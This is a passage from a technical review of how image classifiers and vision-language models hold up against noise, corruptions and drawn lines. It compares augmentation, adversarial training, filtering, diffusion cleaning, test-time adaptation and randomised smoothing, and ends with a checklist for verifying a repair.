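Cutout and CutMix leave the rest of the photograph untouched, so the network is rarely trained on degraded pixels. They may be better suited to occluders, which this test doesn't include. MixUp did far better on Stimberg and colleagues' overlays, where it helped more than any other common augmentation. But on clean pictures, it widened the gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy from 5.7 to 13.9 points. Combining methods can also increase error. Adding AugMix to MixUp raised one network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%.

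*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduces DeepAugment, which distorts photographs by passing them through a network built to sharpen or compress pictures, while randomly zeroing, negating or otherwise scrambling that network's weights and activations. The resulting photographs are distorted but recognisable. The classifier trains on the clean photographs and two distorted sets.

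DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 60.4%, and to 53.6% when combined with AugMix. The combination also lowered the error on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, from 63.9% to 53.2%. On photographs of shop fronts, DeepAugment raised the error from 27.2% to 30.5%, even on pictures from the same source as the training set.

Choosing the most harmful distortions by search is not clearly better than drawing them at random. In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021), mean corruption error went from 82.4% to between 78.3% and 86.4% across four generator networks, and clean accuracy fell by 2 to 18 points with every network.

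The comparison by Rusak and colleagues puts several of these methods on the same network and test files. The figures are ResNet-50's accuracy.

| Training | Clean | All 15 types | 12 types without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Repainted photographs | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Learned blotchy noise and repainted photographs | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

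The last column is the fairer comparison for the noise-trained networks. AugMix does about as well as the strongest combination in that column and has the best clean accuracy.

Fadhilah, Warsito and Faridah (2026) use a simpler recipe in *Enhanced Robustness in Image Classification through DistortionMix*. They leave 70% of the pictures clean and apply each of three alterations to a separate 10%: a contrast change of up to 50%, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05, and salt-and-pepper noise on 1% of the pixels. They fine-tuned more than 15 kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and report that most gained one to two points on the most severe corruptions, with a maximum gain of 13.8 points.

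All three alterations used in training are also in the test, so the average doesn't measure protection against unfamiliar ones. Heavy noise remained difficult for one of the study's best networks, probably because the training noise was so mild. The most robust network was a vision transformer, which scored 89.4% on the most severe corruptions and 97.4% on clean pictures.

### Training against searched noise

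Adversarial training replaces the average over random alterations with the worst case inside a size limit ε:

minimise E[ max over |d| ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + d), y) ]

At each training step, a program searches for the small change d to a picture that most increases the network's error, and the network trains on the changed picture. Such changes are linked to random noise, which suggests that this training should help with noise too.

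Suppose a linear classifier reads a picture correctly and the picture lies at distance D from the boundary where the answer changes. Gaussian noise moves the picture towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. The error rate in noise is therefore

μ = Φ(−D/σ), or D = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below t. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 means D = 0.23. A typical noise pattern of that strength on a CIFAR-10 picture has length 5.5, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy pictures. Moving the boundary out from 0.23 to 0.33 would cut the errors in noise from 1% to about 0.05%.

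Neural networks aren't linear, but those tested in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* mostly had errors at about the distance the formula predicts. So searching for nearby errors and testing with random noise largely measured the same boundary.

Whether adversarial training helps depends on ε, the limit on how much the training images may be changed. Kireev and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different limits on the change to each pixel. With a limit of 1/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 74.6% to 82.7%. With the usual 8/255, it fell to 73.8%, because the network lost too much accuracy overall. Limiting the total length of the change instead worked slightly better (83.4%). On the 100-class ImageNet subset, even the best form of adversarial training gained only 1.3 points, compared with almost 12 points for AugMix with its consistency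 loss.

Differences in how ε was tuned probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. Rusak and colleagues tested published ImageNet networks that had been trained to resist adversarial noise, with ε chosen without corruptions in mind. One of them scored 35.0% on ImageNet-C, ten percentage points below the same network with standard training. In fog, its accuracy was 4.6%, compared with 49.1% for the standard network.

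### Why searched noise gives little protection against strokes

A network trained on searched noise can resist small changes to MNIST's black-and-white digits by thresholding pixel values at about 0.5. It learns nothing about the shape of digits from this shortcut, and thresholding does not remove an added white stroke.

The shortcut also amplifies ordinary noise. With σ = 0.3, about one black pixel in twenty rises above the threshold of 0.5 and turns pure white. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports 78.2% accuracy for such a network at this noise level, compared with 96.9% for a plain one. Under pepper noise, which blackens pixels at random, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%, respectively. The link between robustness to small changes and robustness to noise does not hold here because a threshold is so far from linear.

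Rusak and colleagues compared three ways of training on MNIST with the lines that Mu and Gilmer drew. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of an ordinary network, then that of a specially trained network of the same design.

| Training | Clean | Dotted line | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched noise, limit per pixel | 99.1 → 98.5 | 96 → 78 | 86 → 74 |
| Searched noise, limit on total length | 99.5 → 99.0 | 98 → 98 | 90 → 91 |
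| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 99.1 → 99.3 | 96 → 99 | 86 → 96 |

Training on changes limited in total length (the L2 norm) neither helped nor hurt the classification of pictures with added lines. The tests of such networks used a length of 1.5, which is enough to turn only two black pixels fully white. A white stroke of 40 pixels on a black background has a length of 6.3, far larger than any change the network trained on.

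The last row is the most useful result for strokes, because training on Gaussian noise, which contains no lines, removed more than two thirds of the zigzag errors without reducing accuracy on clean digits. One possible reason comes from the earlier calculation for a filter that covers five pixels in a row. Noise with σ = 0.5 can push the strongest response of such a filter to about 1.8 on an empty background, close to the 2.2 that a real line produces. A network that has learned to ignore those false responses may also ignore some of the responses to a stray line. None of these studies tested this explanation, and the result comes from small digits on a black background. Results on rotated and shifted digits hardly improved.

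### Larger networks and more pictures

Robustness improves slowly with network size. Hendrycks and colleagues measured mean corruption errors of 80.6%, 74.0% and 68.5% for ResNets with 50, 152 and 500 layers in their DeepAugment study. AugMix had reduced the error of a 50-layer network from 80.6% to 68.4%, so on this benchmark improving the training pictures helped about as much as using ten times as many layers.

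Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million labelled photographs, lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 65.8%. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, had a lower error after pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures, but another network of the same type did even better with DeepAugment and AugMix, without the Instagram pictures. The methods that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 web photographs with real blur, which is some evidence that the gains aren't confined to simulated damage.

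Training on altered pictures and on more data helped much less with partly hidden objects. On clothing photographs with heavy occlusion, ResNet-50 scored 41.2 out of 100. Random erasing, which deletes rectangles from pictures during training, raised the score to 42.6, ImageNet-21K pretraining to 43.0, and repainted photographs to 43.2. Scores on ordinary clothing photographs rose by similar amounts, so the networks had become better at clothing in general, not at handling occlusion in particular.

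A large pretrained network may score well on altered pictures because its training data already included similar ones. Instagram pretraining cut one network's error on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions such as drawings and paintings, from 57.5% to 24.2%, whereas ImageNet-21K pretraining lowered ResNet-50's only from 63.9% to 62.8%. ImageNet's collectors deliberately left out drawings and paintings, but Instagram has many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that they couldn't tell, without seeing the Instagram pictures, whether the renditions were new to that network.

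Li and colleagues tested models on LAION-C, a benchmark of invented distortions. Among nine models pretrained on the same web collection, LAION-2B, scores on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks of distribution shift. Models pretrained on the same pictures can therefore perform similarly on familiar damage but differ widely on unfamiliar damage. Size and web data do add some robustness, since the best models matched the best human observers. But the distortions were also hard for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, despite their enormous training sets.

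To separate robustness from familiarity, a tester can do the following:

- search the training pictures, or their captions, for the perturbation, where the collection is public
- invent a perturbation that is unlikely to exist on the web, and set its severity so that people lose as much accuracy to it as to a common one
- compare the model's losses on the two

If a model classifies blurred pictures as well as people do but fails on pictures altered with an invented pattern, much of its apparent robustness probably comes from having seen blurry pictures in training.

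### Choosing a repair

When the perturbation is known, training on it is the best choice. Keeping half the pictures clean is a good starting point, and the perturbation should vary in strength, position and shape as widely as it will in use. If it varies less, the network may not learn to handle the full range. Volokitin and colleagues' networks, for example, learned to ignore flankers at only one distance.

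Training on the same perturbation the network will face doesn't guarantee good results. A network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 classified 99.4% of its noisy training pictures correctly but only 62.2% of new ones with the same noise. Such a gap is a reason to add more training pictures. If accuracy is also poor on the training pictures, the network may be too small or the pictures too damaged to recognize.

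When the perturbation is unknown, a sensible start is to take the largest pretrained network the budget allows and train it further with broad augmentation. The table lists gains on perturbation types that were absent from the training pictures.

| Test | Training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, weather and digital changes on photographs | AugMix | 42.3% | 50.4% |
| The same | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 42.3% | 47.1% |
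| Unusual patterns and noises on photographs (ImageNet-C-bar) | DeepAugment with AugMix | 42.3% | 51.7% |
| Zigzag across a digit | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 86% | 96% |

The gains on photographs are five to nine points, and the networks still misclassify nearly half of the altered pictures. All three gains were measured on ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A network pretrained on web pictures has less room to improve, because its training data probably already included many of these alterations.

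On CIFAR-10, noise training with σ = 0.1 lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 19.4%. A classifier that has to work in fog or dim light should therefore also be trained on contrast changes, and testers should score it separately in those conditions.

None of these studies measured whether training improves accuracy on photographs with unfamiliar kinds of lines drawn on them. The evidence from digits suggests combining noise with random lines of many widths, lengths and colours in training, and keeping one family of marks, such as curves or crosses, for the final test. Settings such as σ or the share of clean pictures should be chosen on a third set of perturbations, because choosing them on the final test would tune the network to marks that are supposed to be unfamiliar.

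## Repair by cleaning the picture or adapting the model at test time

Retraining a classifier isn't always possible, because the original training pictures may be unavailable or the network may cost too much to train again. The user can instead clean each picture before classifying it, adjust the network to the pictures it receives in use, or take a majority vote of its predictions on many noisy copies of each picture. For vision-language models, researchers have also tried to make the models' internal features more resistant to noise. The evidence for all of these repairs is much stronger for noise than for patterns and lines.

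### Filters

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 by 3 block around it, which works well against salt-and-pepper noise. Suppose the noise has turned 10% of a digit's black background pixels white. After filtering, a background pixel is white only if at least five of the nine pixels in its block were white. The chance of that is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.0009

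so the filter leaves about one white speck per 1,100 background pixels.

A 3 by 3 median filter does not remove a long white line two pixels wide, because six of the nine pixels in the block around each line pixel are white. A 5 by 5 median filter removes the line, since at most 10 of the 25 pixels are white, but it also removes every stroke of the digit that is two pixels wide.

Erosion followed by dilation also separates strokes only by width. Erosion keeps a pixel white only if its whole 3 by 3 block is white, and dilation then turns the neighbours of every surviving pixel white again. If the digit's strokes are four pixels wide and the stray line is two, the line disappears and the digit survives almost unchanged. If both are two pixels wide, both disappear, including the place where they cross, because no 3 by 3 block there is entirely white, while a 2 by 2 block would keep both. No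 block size removes the line and keeps the digit when their widths match.

*Counteracting Dark Web Text-Based CAPTCHA with Generative Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed five standard ways of preparing CAPTCHA pictures, including smoothing, erosion and dilation. Some reduce dots or colour differences, but none deals with curves, which look so much like the characters that trying to remove them may remove characters too.

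### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A learned denoiser can use more than a line's width. The most general kind is a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, used one trained on ImageNet photographs to clean pictures before classification:

1. Add Gaussian noise e to the picture x, which gives √a·x + √(1 − a)·e. A smaller a means more noise.
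2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step. It learned from ordinary photographs, so its output tends to look like one.
3. After each step, nudge the result so that its coarse version (shrunk and then enlarged again) stays close to the coarse version of x.
4. Classify both the original and the cleaned picture, and average the class probabilities.

The amount of noise in the first step is a compromise, since too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much erases the object. The scores in the table are low because it gives accuracy only at the highest severity.

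| Network | ImageNet-C, as is | ImageNet-C, cleaned | ImageNet-C-bar, as is | ImageNet-C-bar, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 29.7% | 25.8% | 29.4% |
| Swin-T (a transformer) | 33.1% | 40.0% | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 44.2% | 47.2% | 46.3% |

Cleaning helped every network on ImageNet-C but only the weakest one on the unfamiliar patterns of ImageNet-C-bar. The coarse-version step probably explains part of this. Noise is fine detail, so the model can remove it without changing the coarse version. Using only the cleaned picture, ResNet-50 scored 48.7% on noisy photographs with this step and 19.5% without it. On blurred photographs, the step lowered accuracy slightly, from 13.9% to 12.0%. Fog and low contrast change the coarse version itself, so the step preserves them. It should also preserve large circles laid over a photograph, although Gao and colleagues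 didn't test any.

Averaging the predictions for the original and cleaned pictures limits the damage when cleaning fails. DiffPure, an earlier method designed for adversarial noise, uses neither the coarse-version step nor the averaging, and lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C to 16.8%.

This approach is also slow, taking 13.5 seconds to clean and classify one picture on a graphics card from 2018. A faster sampling method reduced this to 2.4 seconds but lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%.

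*GDA* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the coarse-version step to make cleaning useful beyond noise. It steers the diffusion model towards pictures that look like photographs, keep the original content and get confident, consistent answers from the classifier on several altered copies. The paper reports accuracy gains of 4.4% to 5.0% on ImageNet-C at severity 3. However, if a stray line makes the classifier confident in a wrong class, the confidence reward can steer the cleaning towards that class.

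A diffusion model cannot reliably remove a stroke that resembles the target's strokes. Added noise strong enough to hide a line as bright and thick as the digit's strokes also hides the digit. The model might then leave the line out, because clean digits have no stray lines, or it might redraw the line and the digit together as a different digit.

### Refreshing the stored averages

Schneider and colleagues recomputed batch normalisation's stored means and standard deviations from the altered pictures, which needs no labels. With only a few pictures, the new values are unreliable, so they blended the old and new ones:

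μ = [N/(N + n)] × μ_old + [n/(N + n)] × μ_new

Here n is the number of altered pictures and N sets how much weight the old values get. The variance follows the same formula. In the earlier example, noise raised a feature's mean from 0.10 to 0.22. With N = 16 and n = 8, the blended mean is 0.14, which corrects a third of the shift.

Adapting ResNet-50's batch normalization statistics to the corrupted test pictures cut its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 71.4% with a single picture, 65.0% with eight and 62.2% with all 50,000. One picture helps because each feature has a value at many positions in it. Without the training statistics (N = 0), the network needed about eight pictures to beat the original, and 16 to 32 gave nearly the full benefit. Adaptation also helped a ResNet-50 trained with the data augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix, lowering its error from 53.6%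 to 45.4%.

The repair depends on all the pictures having the same alteration, which is realistic for a dirty lens or a car driving through one sandstorm. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all types and severities together, the error rate hardly changed (61.1% before, 60.9% after), because an average over noise, fog and blur fits none of them. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which has no stored averages, had an error rate of 57.3% on the same mixture.

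Recomputing the averages at test time is also unlikely to remove the harm from a drawn line. In the earlier calculation, a 40-pixel stroke raised a line filter's average response by 0.11, while the filter's response on the stroke itself was 2.2. Subtracting 0.11 everywhere corrects the average but leaves nearly all of the false response.

### Updating the network as it runs

Tent goes further and changes some of the network's parameters during use. It has no labels, so it reduces the entropy of the class probabilities that the network gives for each picture. Entropy here is the measure used earlier for the spread of answers, but with natural logarithms. With two classes, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99% to 1% split only 0.06, so each update makes the network more confident. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports that Tent raised accuracy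 on CIFAR-10-C from 86.9% to 90.9% at the lowest severity and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the highest.

But a network can also reach zero entropy by giving every picture the same label with complete confidence. Its changes build up from batch to batch, so a network that starts to drift can collapse. Gao and colleagues tested this on a stream containing all 15 types of corruption at the highest severity, where random guessing would score 0.1%.

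| Method and stream | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.7% | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| Tent, batches of 64, shuffled | 3.9% | 44.1% | 51.9% |
| Tent, batches of 64, sorted by class | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Tent, one picture at a time, shuffled | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Diffusion cleaning, any order | 29.7% | 40.0% | 44.2% |

Under good conditions, Tent beat diffusion cleaning on the two newer networks and needed much less computation. It failed on ResNet-50 even under those conditions, probably because ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation and the batches mixed different corruptions. Recomputing only the averages on mixed batches also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy, to 10.3%. The two newer networks use layer normalisation, so mixed batches don't cause them this problem.

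Many published gains come from similarly favourable conditions. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, finds that some of the strongest results depend partly on well-mixed batches of 200 pictures. It also finds that methods built around batch normalisation do worse than no adaptation on transformers, which don't use that kind of normalisation. The Swin-T result shows that Tent can still help a transformer, so users have to test it on their particular network.

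Newer methods try to work on one picture at a time. *Mint* (2025), an adaptation method for CLIP, reports the same average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 70.5%, with batches of one and two. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) checks for collapse using one stored representative of each of the K classes. It tracks the largest share of these representatives that the network assigns to a single class. This share is 1/K for a healthy network, or 0.1 for ten digits, and 1 for a fully collapsed one. The order of the incoming pictures doesn't affect it.

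### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, and the most common label wins. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than a certain radius R can alter the winner. If the winning label has probability p, then

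R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

For the proof, they asked how far a change of length d could lower the winner's probability. The worst possible classifier turns out to be a linear one whose boundary lies squarely across the change, and for it the probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s)

This stays above one half as long as d is less than s × Φ⁻¹(p). The guarantee does not depend on how the network works inside.

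With s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The user has to estimate p from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, the user can be 99.9% sure only that p is at least about 0.87, which lowers R to about 0.56.

These are small changes. A length of 0.64 isn't enough to turn one black pixel fully white, and the 40-pixel stroke has a length of 6.3. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the stroke, although the classifier may still read the digit correctly. Certifying a length of 6.3 at s = 0.5 would require p to be within about 10⁻³⁶ of 1. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, they can certify a length of only about 4s.

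More noise and more copies wouldn't solve the problem, because a certificate covers every change of a given length, including those that change the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, a change of length at most 4.5. A classifier certified to a radius of 6.3 around that 3 would have to classify the 5 as a 3.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs because an ordinary network classifies the noisy copies poorly. The table shows the best noise level for each radius and the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

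| Radius | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct and certified | Noise s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 76%. Certifying one photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the method then gave no answer for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close.

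Other certified defences allow changes of any strength but assume they all lie within one small patch. One approach has the network classify many narrow vertical bands of the picture separately, with each band giving one vote. On a picture 28 pixels wide, with wrap-around bands 4 pixels wide, there are 28 bands. A patch 5 pixels wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them, so it can change at most 8 votes. If the winner leads by more than 16 votes, the patch can't change the answer. A line from the left edge to the right touches all 28 bands, so the method can't certify any answer against it. A thin vertical line would touch only a few bands, so the guarantee would still cover it.

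### Denoising inside vision-language models

In a vision-language model, the language model receives one list of numbers for each patch, called a visual token. Ordinary training rewards only correct words, so the language model may use the visual tokens poorly. Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, added a second task. During training, they damage some of the tokens:

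- About 10% of them get Gaussian noise: z' = (1 − t)z + t·e, where t is a random number up to 0.15.
- About 2% disappear, and a learned placeholder takes their place.

From a middle layer of the language model, a small extra network then has to recover the image encoder's clean features for the damaged patches. With y as the clean features and ŷ as the recovered ones, the main added loss is the average of

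| ŷ/|ŷ| − y/|y| |²

over the damaged patches. Two further losses keep the similarities between patches intact and stop the recovered features from becoming alike. Important patches mostly get noise, and unimportant ones mostly get the placeholder. The language model reads patches in order and can't use later ones to fill in a gap, so deleting an important patch would make the task too hard. After training, the damage and the extra network are gone, so the model runs as fast as before.

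Parikh and colleagues tested the models on pictures with noise at the highest severity. The models had trained on noisy tokens but never on noisy pictures. GQA asks about objects and their relations in photographs, TextVQA about text in photographs, and ChartQA about charts. Each cell gives the score on clean pictures, then on noisy ones.

| Model and test | Ordinary training | Latent denoising | Drop, ordinary | Drop, latent denoising |
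|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, GQA | 61.9 → 57.4 | 63.5 → 60.4 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, GQA | 60.2 → 47.3 | 64.6 → 53.7 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 81.8 → 34.1 | 83.7 → 36.5 | 47.7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ChartQA | 83.0 → 23.4 | 85.4 → 26.1 | 59.6 | 59.3 |

With latent denoising, LLaVA gained 3.0 points on noisy GQA pictures, but it also gained 1.6 points on clean ones, so only 1.4 points are a gain in robustness. Latent denoising hardly reduced the drop on text and charts, where noise did the most damage. The tests also included blur, weather and digital changes, but no overlays or drawn lines.

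Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs*, propose a method that needs no training. It groups similar tokens, keeps one from each group and moves it towards the group's centre c:

v' = αv + (1 − α)c, with α = δ²/(r² + δ²)

Here r is the token's distance from the centre and δ is the median distance in the group. A token at the median distance moves halfway to the centre, and one at twice that distance moves 80% of the way. The method assumes that noise has pushed the distant tokens away from where they belong.

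The gains are small and unstable. With 16 of 576 tokens kept and very strong noise (σ = 3), different parts of the paper give the method's score on MM-VET, a test with free-form answers, as 0.140, 0.147 and 0.193. The competing methods scored about 0.13. In one comparison with 50 tokens, moving the tokens lowered the score under the same noise from 0.198 to 0.169. Rossigneux and colleagues suggest that the group centres may be unreliable under heavy noise. The method could also weaken a thin but important part of the target if most tokens in its group show plain background, much as erosion deletes a thin stroke.

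### Verifying a repair

A tester should run the original and the repaired system on the same pictures and check the following:

1. **Clean accuracy.** Smoothing at s = 0.5 cost ResNet-50 nearly 20 points. If the repair refreshes averages, the clean pictures should come in batches of the size expected in use, because small batches give rough averages.
2. **Held-out types.** Diffusion cleaning gained ResNet-50 11 points on ImageNet-C but under 4 on ImageNet-C-bar.
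3. **Other severities.** Tent gained 25 points at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C and 4 at the lowest, so a test at one severity can badly misjudge the gain in ordinary use.
4. **The stream.** A repair that adapts to incoming pictures needs tests with single pictures, pictures sorted by class and mixed perturbations.
5. **Searched perturbations.** The search has to run against the complete repaired system, because lines that fooled the old classifier may fail against the new one while other lines succeed.

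The last check is the easiest to get wrong. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger searches later broke many defences that had seemed to work. Most searches follow the direction in which a small change lowers the correct class's score. If the repair cuts pixel values off at a threshold, small changes often have no effect, so the search stalls and the classifier can look robust even if it isn't. The tester should then also use a search that doesn't rely on this direction, such as one that moves lines at random and keeps the moves that lower the score.

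Repairs that use random noise, such as diffusion cleaning, give a slightly different result each time. The search should therefore average the score over several runs and count a line as a success only if it also works with fresh noise. If a repair adapts to its batch, the other pictures in the batch should stay the same during the search so that the tester can tell whether the line or a change in the batch caused the error.

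The same test should include the random-line control described earlier. If random lines now do little harm but lines found by search cause errors as often as before, the repair protects against accidental marks but not deliberate ones.
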